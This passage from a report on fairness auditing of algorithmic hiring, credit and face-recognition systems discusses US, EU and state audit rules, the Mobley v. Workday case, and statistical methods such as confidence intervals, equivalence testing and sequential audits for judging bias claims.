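The EEOC also plans to rescind the interpretive part of the Uniform Guidelines, including the four-fifths rule. In its agenda, it projected a final rule in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, but National Law Review cautions that such dates are aspirational. Rescinding that part would remove the agency's accepted method for proving that a test is job-related, although courts might continue to treat the method as persuasive.

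Two other proposals would affect the evidence. One would end the requirement to keep records that allow analysis of selection procedures by race, sex and ethnicity. The other would end the annual reports in which private employers with 100 or more employees list their staff by job category, sex and race. If employers stopped collecting these data, plaintiffs and auditors would have to use proxies to infer more people's groups, and the bounds on any gap between groups would widen.

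Private plaintiffs can still bring disparate impact claims under Title VII, and states can enforce their own laws. National Law Review reports that more states and cities are requiring audits of hiring tools or applying their own disparate impact standards. But civil rights advocates warn that new federal policies could make it harder for states to regulate discriminatory AI (Brown, 2026, *Civil Rights Groups Warn AI Could Become the Next Front*).

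### Mobley v. Workday

The most prominent private case about hiring software is Mobley v. Workday, in federal court in California. Derek Mobley sued in 2023, alleging that Workday's algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed disparate impact claims to proceed on the theory that Workday acted as an agent of the employers.

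In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age discrimination claim. The Uniform Guidelines do not apply to age discrimination, so the four-fifths rule has no formal role in that claim, and rescinding the guidelines would not affect the claim. The employer also has a different defence, because the age discrimination statute lets it justify a practice by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

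In the latest reported ruling, from June 2026, the judge refused to dismiss claims against Workday (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). The surviving claims include some under California's employment discrimination law. Workday had argued that this law did not apply, a position the judge called "odd" at an earlier hearing (Law360, *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*).

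None of these rulings depended on statistical evidence. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation. The 2025 decision settled only whether the applicants had enough in common to proceed together for the time being.

If the court reaches the merits, statistical significance may be the easiest part to establish. Workday has said its software rejected about 1.1 billion applications during the period in question, and with that many, even a trivial gap between groups would be statistically significant. The parties are more likely to dispute which applications should be compared with each other, since different employers use the software for different jobs. They will also have to separate the software's effect from the employers' decisions and from differences in applicants' qualifications.

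## How audit rules choose the data, and the debates over auditing

In a lawsuit, the parties argue about the right test sample after someone has complained. Audit rules make a firm test its classifier earlier, and some of them settle in advance which data it must use. The rules differ on almost every point that can change the result:

| Rule | Who picks the test sample | Population it must represent | Uncertainty to report | What follows from a bad result |
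|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 (hiring and promotion) | The employer or vendor, with the auditor | None specified | Number of people whose group is unknown | Publication |
| EU AI Act (high-risk systems) | The developer | The people and setting the system is meant for | No fixed form | Correction or withdrawal, if the system breaches the Act |
| Colorado, draft insurance rule of 2023 | The rule itself | The insurer's own applicants | A significance test | Further tests to find the cause |
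| California, employment rules of 2025 | The employer, if it tests at all | None specified | None | Possible evidence in a discrimination case |

### New York City's Local Law 144

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) forbids employers to use an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the required calculations. For a tool that selects people, the auditor computes selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by every combination of the two. The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website.

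Audits normally use historical data, meaning records from the tool's actual use. An employer with too few records for "a statistically significant bias audit" may instead use other data, which the rule calls test data. The rule doesn't define the quoted phrase, which makes little sense literally because statistical significance is a property of a difference. An audit that found equal selection rates among a million applicants would not be statistically significant. The department probably meant a large enough sample, but it gives no number. In its examples, six months of records are too few for one agency, and three years are enough for another employer.

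The historical data may come from several employers. An employer that already uses the tool can rely on pooled data if it gives the auditor its own records, but the rule sets no minimum share for those records. Suppose an employer selects 50 of 100 men and 25 of 100 women, an impact ratio of 0.5. If its records are added to a pool of 50,000 men and 50,000 women from employers that select half of each group, the published ratio will be 0.999. Even an employer with plenty of data may choose between its own records and the pool, so it can compare the two results and publish the better one.

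The auditor may leave out the impact ratio of any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, but the summary must still give the category's size, its selection rate and the reason for the omission. A category's share of the data is a poor guide to how precise its selection rate is. In a pool of a million applicants, the auditor could leave out the ratio for a group of 19,000, even though that group's selection rate would be very precise. In one of the department's examples, with 168 applicants, the exception does not cover a group of four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander women. Two of them have high scores, which gives the group an impact ratio of 0.67, and one more high score would have raised it to 1.

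For tools that produce scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. The impact ratio depends on this threshold, and few employers interview half of their applicants. If two equally large groups have normally distributed scores with means a quarter of a standard deviation apart, the ratio is 0.82 at the median but 0.64 for an employer that interviews only the top 10%.

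The rule doesn't require confidence intervals. It requires audits to report how many people are of unknown sex or race, but not how many of them the tool selected. In the department's main example, the tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 white applicants, a ratio of selection rates of 0.84. The race of another 250 applicants is unknown. If all of them were Black, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27, depending on how many of them the tool selected.

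Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum, so an employer that reports a ratio of 0.3 can keep using the tool under that law. The employer can still face a discrimination claim, in which the published figure may be evidence against it.

### Compliance with Local Law 144

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, in *Auditing the Audits* (2025), collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. These covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. The employers without audits may not have broken the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that weighs a score equally with an interview can decide that its tool is exempt. Wright and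 colleagues coined the title phrase of *Null Compliance* (2024) for this situation, in which an outsider can't tell an exempt employer from one that ignores the law.

About 75% of the reports used historical data and 16% used test data, while the rest did not make the source clear. Some of the test data had no clear connection to real applicants. One audit used scores from a random number generator, and another used data that gave every group the same selection rate. When audits pooled data from several employers, readers often could not tell how much came from the employer that posted the report. Several employers' audits of tools from the vendor HireVue contained identical figures, probably because they shared the same analysis.

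At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. Wright and colleagues had found that 96% of the ratios in an earlier, smaller collection were above 0.8. The two findings are compatible because each audit contains many ratios. The department's main example has 23. If each ratio had an independent 4% chance of being below 0.8, about 61% of audits of that size would include at least one below 0.8.

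Some of the low ratios are probably due to chance. Gerchick and colleagues did not test them for significance, and none came from comparisons by sex alone, which have the fewest and usually the largest groups. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group was selected at less than four-fifths of the white rate. The rest showed no clear pattern.

Missing data had a larger effect. In 83% of the audits, race or sex was unknown for some applicants, and in several these applicants far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues computed bounds by assigning all the unknown applicants to one group at a time while keeping the other groups' rates fixed, and found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. They consider it unlikely that all the unknown applicants belong to one group, so they also tried dividing them among the groups in the same proportions as the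 known applicants. This reduced the figure to 28%. In the department's main example, the second assumption gives Black applicants a ratio between 0.77 and 0.94, so the verdict under the four-fifths rule would still be uncertain.

The New York State Comptroller reviewed the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller found at least 17 potential problems among the same 32 companies. The Comptroller's staff also made test calls to the city's complaint line, and 75% never reached the department. These were failures to check whether firms followed the rule, so they don't show how many tools were biased.

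The department agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Employers face penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has gained money, staff and a research division under Commissioner Sam Levine, and that algorithmic decisions are one of its priorities. Better enforcement would produce more audits, but they would still follow the same rules on pooling and small groups.

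### The EU AI Act

Unlike New York's law, the EU's AI Act of 2024 does not prescribe a fairness measure, but it specifies much more about the population. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. Most of these duties fall on the provider, the firm that develops the system. A bank that only uses a scoring system is a deployer, with duties such as monitoring and human oversight, but it becomes a provider if it substantially modifies the system.

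Article 10 requires the data used to train, validate and test a system to be relevant and "sufficiently representative", with suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the provider intends the system to be used. The data must also reflect the geographical and social setting, as far as the system's purpose requires. A provider that tested a credit model only on customers in Germany would have trouble defending its use in Romania. The provider must also look for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination and take appropriate measures to prevent and reduce them.

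A sample with equal numbers from each group usually gives a more precise estimate of the gap between groups than one that mirrors the population. Article 10 requires data that suit the system's purpose but does not require them to mirror the population, so the provider should be able to justify an equal sample if the people in it are typical of their own group.

Article 9 requires the provider to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds it defined beforehand. This offers some protection against d-hacking, because a provider that changes its metric after a bad result should leave a trace in its documentation. But the provider still chooses the metrics and thresholds, and for most high-risk systems outside biometrics it also assesses its own compliance. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting a standard on managing bias, prEN 18283. If the European Commission accepts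 the final version and publishes its reference, providers that follow the standard will be presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers.

A provider that has reason to think its system breaches the Act must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. The Act sets no maximum gap, so an authority would have to show that the provider's data or precautions were inadequate. A gap of 12 points would not by itself prove that. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms.

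An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed these duties. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems in the listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Older guidance often still lists August 2026 as the start date. IT Finanzmagazin's *Für den Bias-Test im Kreditscoring bleibt nur ein Jahr* (2026) reports that Isaca, an association of IT auditors and other specialists, is urging banks to test now, because retraining a biased model takes months.

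The amendment also makes testing easier. EU data protection law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnic origin, religion and health. The new Article 4a lets providers and deployers use such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must replace names with pseudonyms, limit access, delete the data after the check and document their reasons. The original Act allowed this only for providers of high-risk systems. A bank that has never asked for customers' ethnic origin will still have to ask for it or infer it, and if many customers refuse to answer, the bounds on the gap will remain wide.

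### State rules in Colorado and California

A draft rule that Colorado's Division of Insurance published in September 2023 is far more specific. It would apply to life insurers that use outside data about consumers, or models based on such data. Insurers would infer applicants' race from their names and addresses, and use a regression to compare the approval rates of Black, Hispanic and Asian or Pacific Islander applicants with that of white applicants. If a difference was statistically significant and at least 5 percentage points, the insurer would have to investigate which data contributed to it. Premiums would have a similar test, with a threshold of 5%.

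The Colorado draft's limit of five percentage points on the gap in approval rates is as strict as the four-fifths rule when the most favoured group's approval rate is 25%, because four-fifths of 25% is 20%. The draft's limit is stricter above that rate and looser below it. Life insurers approve most applicants, so a limit on the gap suits them better than it would suit an employer with hundreds of applicants for each job.

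Also requiring statistical significance makes the test lenient for small insurers. With 1,000 white and 100 Black applicants, approval rates of 90% and 84% do not differ significantly at the 5% level, so the insurer could stop testing. With ten times as many applicants, the same difference would be significant, and the insurer would have to run further tests. But the draft fixes the population, the measure and the threshold in advance, which leaves an insurer fewer ways to choose a favourable result. Its main weakness is that names and addresses identify race imperfectly, and the resulting errors can make the gap look larger or smaller.

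California sets no numerical standard for bias tests. Its employment regulations on automated decision systems, in effect since October 2025, confirm that the state's discrimination law covers these tools. In a lawsuit, a court can consider whether the employer tested for bias, how good and recent the test was, what it found and how the employer responded. Employers must keep the relevant records for four years. They have a reason to test well, because a poor test or an ignored result could count against them, but they have to guess what a court will consider good enough. In July 2026 legislators were considering further bills on testing and transparency, according to PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026).

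### Internal and independent auditors

In *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, Cen and Alur distinguish auditors by their relationship to the firm they audit. Internal auditors work for the firm. External auditors are independent but hired by the firm, while third-party auditors, such as a regulator's staff or journalists, have no contract with it. The EU relies mostly on internal assessment for high-risk systems, while New York requires an external auditor with no financial interest in the employer or the vendor.

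Internal auditors know the system and can test it at every stage, including before the firm uses it on real applicants. They can also arrange for the firm to collect missing data. Their weakness is that their employer benefits from a good result. An external auditor has a weaker form of the same problem, because a firm that dislikes one auditor's methods can hire another next year. Gerchick and colleagues looked at an auditor that declared whether tools had "passed", and found no published audit in which a tool had failed. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because a firm whose tool failed might have stopped using it and had nothing to publish.

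Third-party auditors avoid this conflict, but they often have to work without the firm's cooperation. Financial auditing offers a possible compromise. In the United States, a public board oversees the private auditors of listed companies. Gerchick and colleagues raise the possibility of licensing or accrediting algorithm auditors. Licensing would help most if it came with rules on sampling, because even an honest auditor who follows New York's rule can publish a pooled ratio that hides a disparity at one employer.

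### Access to models and data

Cen and Alur examine what auditors can achieve with black-box access, which lets them enter any inputs but see only the outputs. The firm does not have to reveal its code, which it may regard as a trade secret, and auditors can repeat a test cheaply after every update. They can also change one fact at a time, for example by submitting the same application under two names.

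They argue that such tests show exactly how the system would behave in practice. That is true only if the firm gives the auditor the version it uses, with the same settings. Cen and Alur offer US car regulation as a model for AI audits, but Volkswagen cheated under that regulation by programming diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and pollute less during them.

Casper and colleagues (2024) argue for more access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. With outputs alone, an auditor struggles to understand a system as a whole, can't study its parts separately and can't suggest how to repair it. They propose letting auditors run any test they want on the firm's own computers, without seeing the model's internal numbers directly. Cen and Alur accept that auditors often need more information, but doubt that they need access to everything the developer did.

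Access to applicants' records may matter more than access to the model for measuring a gap in selection rates. An auditor with black-box access can learn how a hiring model treats experienced and inexperienced people, but not how many of the women who apply are experienced, and the gap depends on both. Someone with only a table listing past applicants, their groups and the decision on each one could calculate last year's gap without using the model. Gerchick and colleagues note that auditors who worked under Local Law 144 reported serious difficulty getting the data they needed.

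### Published and confidential results

Publication lets outsiders check the auditors. Researchers discovered the random test scores, duplicated results and missing data in New York because employers had to post summaries. But they spent hundreds of hours finding the reports, and some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that firms submit audits to the regulator, which would keep every version on a public site.

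The argument for keeping audits confidential is that publishing them discourages employers from finding problems. A published ratio of 0.7 invites a lawsuit, so an employer may look less hard, choose a more flattering sample or decide that its tool is exempt. DLA Piper advises employers to consider a "privileged" review of their audits with outside lawyers, which opponents in a lawsuit generally could not demand to see. A firm may investigate more candidly if the review is privileged, but it can also keep the results from the people affected.

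The two sides are partly arguing about different documents. A regulator could receive the full records, including every test the firm ran, and publish the sample sizes, the rates, the intervals and the source of the data. Test sets could stay confidential, since the regulator could publish the result without revealing the cases.

### Undeserved legitimacy

Local Law 144 requires only that bias be measured and the results published, but some news reports said it made companies prove that their software was free of bias. Vendors have made similar claims. Gerchick and colleagues found one audit, based entirely on test data, that marked every result green for "clear". Another vendor said its audit had ensured that its screening was not influenced by "any biases", but the published version omitted the number of applicants in each group. Such claims may discourage rejected applicants from complaining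 and reassure employers that would otherwise have tested the tool themselves.

Auditors would not solve this by refusing to give a verdict, because vendors would still supply their own. Gerchick and colleagues therefore want auditors to state a conclusion and to follow published guidelines in reaching it. Those guidelines would have to let an auditor conclude that the data are inadequate. Otherwise, when most of a tool's applicants did not state their race, the auditor would have to pass or fail the tool without justification.

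Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) argue in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* that auditors usually start after an institution has decided what the system should predict, and so never question whether that goal is just. They call the result "bias laundering", in which a political choice becomes a technical target, passes a technical test and is presented to the public with an auditor's approval. Their example is a 2019 study of an algorithm that selected US patients for extra care by predicting their health costs. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs. Using a closer measure of need would have raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

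This example supports only part of their argument. In 2019, the researchers found the problem statistically, by comparing how ill Black and white patients with the same score were. A fairness audit can therefore expose a bad goal if the auditor measures the outcome that matters instead of the one the developer chose. But Amsterdam could not have settled by measurement whether it should investigate welfare applicants in their homes at all, even if its model had burdened every group equally.

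Ragnedda and Ruiu propose that audits also report who defined the problem, who controls the system, who benefits, who is harmed by its errors, and who can contest a decision. They would add these questions to existing impact assessments instead of creating a new agency. The answers would help an elected body or a regulator decide whether a system should be used. An auditor has no special authority to make that decision.

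### Conflicting demands on firms

By contrast, Bambauer and Zarsky (2025) argue in *Fair-Enough AI* that fairness rules put firms in an impossible position. Governments ask for AI that is accurate, unbiased, private and transparent, but rarely say which goal has priority. Once a developer has made every improvement that doesn't set back another goal, further progress on one goal means doing worse on another. A critic can then always find some way in which the system is unfair.

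Bambauer and Zarsky imagine a court choosing among three tools that predict whether defendants would be dangerous if released before trial. The first is fairly accurate but overestimates the risk of Black and male defendants more often. The second makes errors equally often for every group but slightly more errors overall. The third is as accurate as the first and as neutral as the second, but it needs more sensitive personal data. None of the government frameworks they examined specifies which tool to choose. Where the law sets no priorities, they would accept any system whose developer had weighed the trade-offs carefully and deliberately.

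The mathematics supports them up to a point, since equalized odds and demographic parity generally can't both hold when base rates differ. But many systems can still improve on one measure without getting worse on another. Auerbach and colleagues found that a hospital could have chosen sicker patients from both groups while narrowing the gap between them. Bambauer and Zarsky accept that regulators should act against such needless bias, so the disagreement is mostly about who must show whether a better system exists. Outside critics usually lack the data needed to look for one, which developers usually have.

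Their standard would also be easy to abuse if a firm could explain its priorities after seeing the results. A firm whose model fails on selection rates but passes on true positive rates could say it had always cared more about the second. The AI Act's requirement to define metrics and thresholds before testing would make that harder. Local Law 144 avoids the conflict between measures by prescribing one, but gives no guidance on what ratio is acceptable. Colorado's draft does the most to answer the complaint, because an insurer would know the measure and the threshold before testing.

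## How a regulator can decide from a range

A rule that sets the measure and the threshold in advance, as Colorado's draft does, can still give an arbitrary verdict when the estimate is close to the threshold. An impact ratio of 0.79 fails the four-fifths rule and one of 0.81 passes it, even if both come from samples so small that the true ratio could be 0.6 or 1. A regulator who has a range as well as an estimate can see whether the evidence supports either verdict.

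*Same Model, Different People* (2026) reports fairness verdicts that changed when the same models ran with different kinds of computer arithmetic, some less precise than others. A model passed if its fairness gap stayed within 5 percentage points. In 17 of 60 cases, the gap's confidence interval contained the 5-point threshold. Changing the arithmetic reversed the verdict in six of those 17 cases and in none of the other 43. The researchers looked for this pattern only after seeing their results, and it had an exception. When they used a different cut-off for a positive decision, one verdict changed although its interval, 6.5 to 8.1 points, did not contain 5.

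Ranges also make audits easier to compare. Suppose one auditor tests a classifier on 400 people from group A and 50 from group B and finds an impact ratio of 0.76, while another tests it on 4,000 and 500 people and finds 0.84. Under the four-fifths rule, the classifier fails the first audit and passes the second. But the 95% confidence intervals are 0.53 to 1.10 and 0.75 to 0.94, so the results are compatible, and the larger audit is more precise.

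Using a range also makes selective reporting harder. In the earlier example of ten models, each with a true gap of 10 points, the lowest estimate averaged 3.8 points and would pass a tolerance of 5. The interval around that estimate would run from about −4 to 12 points, which includes the true gap and does not support a claim of compliance. But a firm can still report the most favourable of several intervals, so a regulator also needs to know how many tests the firm ran.

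### Three verdicts instead of two

Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, propose a rule with three outcomes. They designed it for prices, but it works equally well for selection rates:

- The classifier is compliant if the whole range lies within the tolerance.
- It is in breach if the whole range lies outside the tolerance.
- The result is inconclusive if the range contains values on both sides.

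With two groups, a classifier passes the four-fifths rule if the ratio of B's selection rate to A's is between 0.8 and 1.25. Above 1.25, A's rate is less than four-fifths of B's. The table shows the three-way rule's results for a classifier that selects 50% of group A and 38% of group B at each of three sample sizes.

| People tested, A and B | 95% interval for the ratio | 95% interval for the gap | Evidence of a gap | Verdict under the four-fifths rule |
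|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 and 50 | 0.53 to 1.10 | −2.3 to 26.3 points | No | Inconclusive |
| 4,000 and 500 | 0.68 to 0.85 | 7.5 to 16.5 points | Yes | Inconclusive |
| 40,000 and 5,000 | 0.73 to 0.79 | 10.6 to 13.4 points | Yes | Breach |

The smallest sample is too small to show whether the classifier favours group A or whether the ratio is below 0.8. With ten times as many people, the interval for the ratio excludes 1, so the classifier favours group A, but the true ratio could still be above or below 0.8. Only the largest sample shows a breach.

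Even a large sample can miss a breach. If the true rates for two groups are 50% and 38%, an audit of 40,000 people from the first group and 5,000 from the second shows a breach about 78% of the time. An audit of 4,000 and 500 people shows one only about 14% of the time.

The rule works only if the range includes all the known uncertainty. If group membership is unknown for many people, the regulator should use the identification bounds, widened for sampling error. In the earlier lending example, the bounds ran from −13 to +28 points, so testing more applicants of the same kind would not have produced a verdict at a tolerance of 10 points.

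A regulator can also require different strengths of evidence for different purposes. In the sample of 4,000 and 500 people, if the true ratio were exactly 0.8, chance would produce a ratio of 0.76 or lower about 19% of the time. That is too often to justify a penalty under the usual 5% limit, but a screening programme that accepts a 20% risk of a false alarm would open an inquiry. Tang and colleagues build separate tests for the two purposes. Their test for certifying a violation keeps the risk of a false finding at 5% if the true gap exactly equals the tolerance, and the risk falls towards zero in large samples if the gap is smaller. Their screening tests allow more false alarms near the tolerance to miss fewer violations.

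### The burden of proof

When the evidence is inconclusive, the outcome depends on who has to prove what. The usual significance test starts from the assumption that the classifier treats the groups equally, and the auditor has to refute it. Suppose the true rates are 50% for the first group and 38% for the second. A firm that tests 400 people from the first group and 50 from the second will pass about 62% of the time, while a firm that tests 4,000 and 500 will almost never pass, so firms benefit from collecting little data.

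Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof by assuming that the disparity exceeds the tolerance unless the firm shows otherwise. It comes from drug regulation, where manufacturers use it to show that two medicines work in the same way. Under the four-fifths rule, the firm must pass two tests, one showing that the ratio is above 0.8 and the other that it is below 1.25, each with a 5% risk of error. This is the same as requiring the whole 90% confidence interval to lie between 0.8 and 1.25. A 90% interval is enough because an unacceptable ratio can lie beyond only one of the two limits, and the interval misses the true ratio on each side only 5% of the time.

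Under this test, firms with small samples fail instead of passing. Suppose a classifier selects exactly half of the 400 people in group A and half of the 50 in group B. Its 90% interval is 0.78 to 1.28, so the firm cannot prove compliance even though the observed rates are equal. The next table shows roughly how many people from each group a firm must test to have an 80% chance of passing.

| Selection rate of the more favoured group | People per group if the true ratio is 1 | People per group if the true ratio is 0.9 |
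|---|---|---|
| 50% | 340 | 990 |
| 30% | 800 | 2,240 |
| 10% | 3,100 | 8,520 |

Black and colleagues argue that a firm claiming its model is fair should bear the burden of proving that its fairness results are reliable. US courts have long required plaintiffs to show that a disparity is not due to chance or a conveniently chosen comparison, mainly to screen out weak claims, and Black and colleagues think firms should face comparable scrutiny. Huang and Hooker add that the firm controls the system being tested and can usually collect more data, which a rejected applicant cannot do.

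Small firms would find compliance hardest to prove. An employer that selects 10% of its applicants and receives 200 applications a year could not prove compliance within a decade, however fair its classifier, while a large competitor with a less fair classifier might do so in a month. A regulator could let small employers rely on pooled evidence from the vendor, but this can hide a disparity at one employer. The regulator could also let them combine several years of applications, if the classifier stays the same. Or it could exempt them from proving compliance in advance and rely on complaints, which would leave their applicants with less protection.

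The burden of proof should probably also depend on what the regulator is deciding. A firm that asks for approval, or advertises its classifier as fair, can reasonably be expected to support the claim. A regulator that wants to fine a firm should have to show a breach. A firm with an inconclusive result would then receive neither approval nor a fine.

Some firms already use tests of this kind voluntarily. Anterior makes software for prior authorization, in which a US health insurer decides whether to approve a treatment before the patient receives it. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) rejects equal approval rates as a goal, because legitimate clinical differences between groups can affect approvals. Instead, the company checks whether the confidence intervals for differences in error rates fall within a tolerance band it set beforehand.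 An outside regulator would still have to decide whether the band was narrow enough.

### The dispute over police face recognition

A dispute over face recognition in London shows what can happen when people treat a lack of significant differences as proof of equality. The Metropolitan Police uses cameras that compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist and alert officers when the similarity exceeds a threshold. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute, tested the system for the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police. NPL scientist Tony Mansfield reported the results in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (2023). According to the official summary, Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023), differences between demographic groups were not statistically significant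 at some settings.

The Metropolitan Police cited the study to support its claim that it used the system without bias. An expert rejected that claim in August 2025, and the OECD's *Metropolitan Police's Use of Live Facial Recognition Sparks Bias and Rights Concerns* (2025) summarises the criticism as insufficient data. The test reportedly produced few false alerts at the settings in question.

A test's ability to detect bias depends more on the number of errors than on the number of faces scanned. Suppose a test scans equal numbers of Black and white people and produces five false alerts. If the system is unbiased, each alert is equally likely to involve either group, so the chance that all five involve the same group is 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 6.25%. Even the most one-sided result is therefore not significant at the 5% level, so a test with five or fewer false alerts cannot show a significant difference,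 however biased the system is.

Raising the threshold reduces false alerts but also makes bias harder to detect. Biometric Update reports in *UK MPs examine Met police use of facial recognition* that Mansfield told members of Parliament the system became biased against Black people at low thresholds, though he believed the police did not use them. The bias may disappear at higher thresholds, or there may be too few errors left to reveal it.

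The verdict also depends on whether the regulator sets a tolerance for the gap between two groups' false alert rates or for their ratio. If a system produces no false alerts in 3,000 scans of a group, its true false alert rate for that group is probably below 0.1%, because a higher rate would produce at least one alert in about 95% of such tests. If the true rates for both groups are below 0.1%, the gap between them is less than 0.1 percentage points, which would satisfy almost any tolerance. But one rate could still be ten times the other without the test detecting it, and a rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag thousands of people in a city where cameras scan millions of faces.

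Results from actual use have the same problem. *The Met Police’s use of live facial recognition branded “chilling” by campaigners*, by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, draws on a police report covering more than three million scanned faces, in which 80% of the people wrongly flagged were Black. The 95% interval for that share is about 44% to 97% if the figure means 8 of 10 people, and 71% to 87% if it means 80 of 100. A regulator also needs to know what share of the people scanned were Black. If half were, chance would produce at least 8 Black people among 10 wrongly flagged about 5.5% of the time, compared with about 0.3% if a third were.

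NPL found much clearer differences in another tool, which searches the images in the national police database. At a lower setting, the tool produced false matches for 0.04% of white subjects, 4% of Asian subjects and 5.5% of Black subjects, according to an entry in the AI Incident Database. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. The Home Office replied that it had bought a new algorithm with "no statistically significant" bias. Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm*, which describes NPL's test of another live system, also reported differences that were not significant at two thresholds. To judge such statements, a regulator needs the number of errors in each group and the largest disparity the data cannot rule out.

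Essex Police paused its live face recognition after a study found that the cameras were significantly more likely to identify Black people than others, as Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. The likelihood of being identified is a different measure from the rate of false alerts, so the finding does not contradict the NPL results. The force stopped using the technology while the question was open but did not abandon it.

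### Choosing among four actions

A regulator can weigh the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let P be the probability that the classifier is in breach. Acting has a lower expected cost than not acting if

P > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed breach)

In the sample of 400 and 50 people, the Bayesian calculation with a uniform prior gave a 59% probability that the true ratio was below 0.8. If a false alarm and a missed breach are equally harmful, the regulator should act on any probability above 50%, so it should act here. If a false alarm is three times as harmful, the regulator should act only above 75%.

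*What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* develops this idea into a rule called Statistical Actionability. The rule uses four pieces of evidence: the observed gap, the probability that the true gap is large enough to matter, the width of the confidence interval, and the number of relevant cases in the smaller group. It then recommends one of four actions:

- correct the system, if the evidence of a significant problem is strong and precise
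- collect more data, if the gap may be important but the evidence is inadequate
- monitor the system, if there is a possible concern that does not yet justify either of the first two actions
- do nothing for now

The researchers compared the rule with simpler ones in simulations, where they knew whether each system needed correction. They scored the rules by their errors, counting missed bias more heavily than false alarms.

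| Rule | False alarms | Missed bias | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the observed gap alone | 37.4% | 16.1% | 1.195 |
| Act on the precision of the interval alone | 22.7% | 44.8% | 1.624 |
| Always correct the system | 99.5% | 0.5% | 1.505 |
| Statistical Actionability | 3.7% | 4.8% | 0.966 |

The new rule cost 19.2% less than acting on the gap alone. The error rates fell much further than the cost did, probably because collecting data and monitoring add to the cost. The second row shows the risk of using ranges crudely, because a rule that considered only precision missed almost half of the real problems and cost more than ignoring uncertainty altogether.

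The researchers also applied the rule to 38 audits of standard research datasets. Acting on the gap alone, an auditor would have called for a correction in 32 of them. Under the new rule, the auditor would have called for a correction in eight, more data in 20, monitoring in six and no action in four. Nobody knows the right answer in these cases, so the comparison can't show whether the new rule gives better advice.

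When serious bias was very rare in the simulations, a version of the rule with recalibrated thresholds became too cautious, and its cost was 54.5% above the lowest achievable. In four other settings, its cost stayed within 2% of the lowest. For rare but serious harm, the paper recommends other approaches, such as sampling more people from the affected group or taking precautions before the evidence is complete. The study did not follow any real organisation's decisions, and the 19.2% figure depends on the costs the researchers chose.

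### Collecting data until a verdict is possible

A regulator that needs more data must decide when to stop collecting it. An auditor cannot simply repeat an ordinary significance test after every batch, because each test is another chance for a false alarm. If there is no true gap, testing at the 5% level after each of five equal batches produces a false alarm about 14% of the time, and after each of ten, about 19%.

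*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* uses a rule designed for repeated checking:

1. Get the classifier's decision on one randomly chosen person.
2. Find the selection rates that best fit all the decisions so far, once assuming that the gap is within the tolerance and once assuming that it is larger.
3. Calculate how probable the decisions are under each pair of rates, and divide the figure for a breach by the figure for compliance.
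4. Declare a breach if the result is at least 16, and compliance if it is at most 0.21. Otherwise, return to step 1.
5. Declare the audit inconclusive after 4,000 people, or when no more people are available.

The limits come from target error rates of 5% for false findings of a breach and 20% for missed breaches (0.80/0.05 = 16 and 0.20/0.95 = 0.21). The researchers do not guarantee these error rates, because the formula comes from a simpler problem with only two possible sets of rates. They tested the method on models that predict income from census data, with a tolerance of 5 points and 20 runs per model.

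| Measure and data | True gap | Average number of people | Correct verdict | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rates, 1994 census | 17.2 points | 191 | 100% | 0% |
| Selection rates, California 2018 | 9.2 points | 2,349 | 75% | 25% |
| True positive rates, California 2018 | 2.0 points | 2,711 | 70% | 30% |
| True positive rates, 1994 census | 7.5 points | 2,751 | 20% | 80% |

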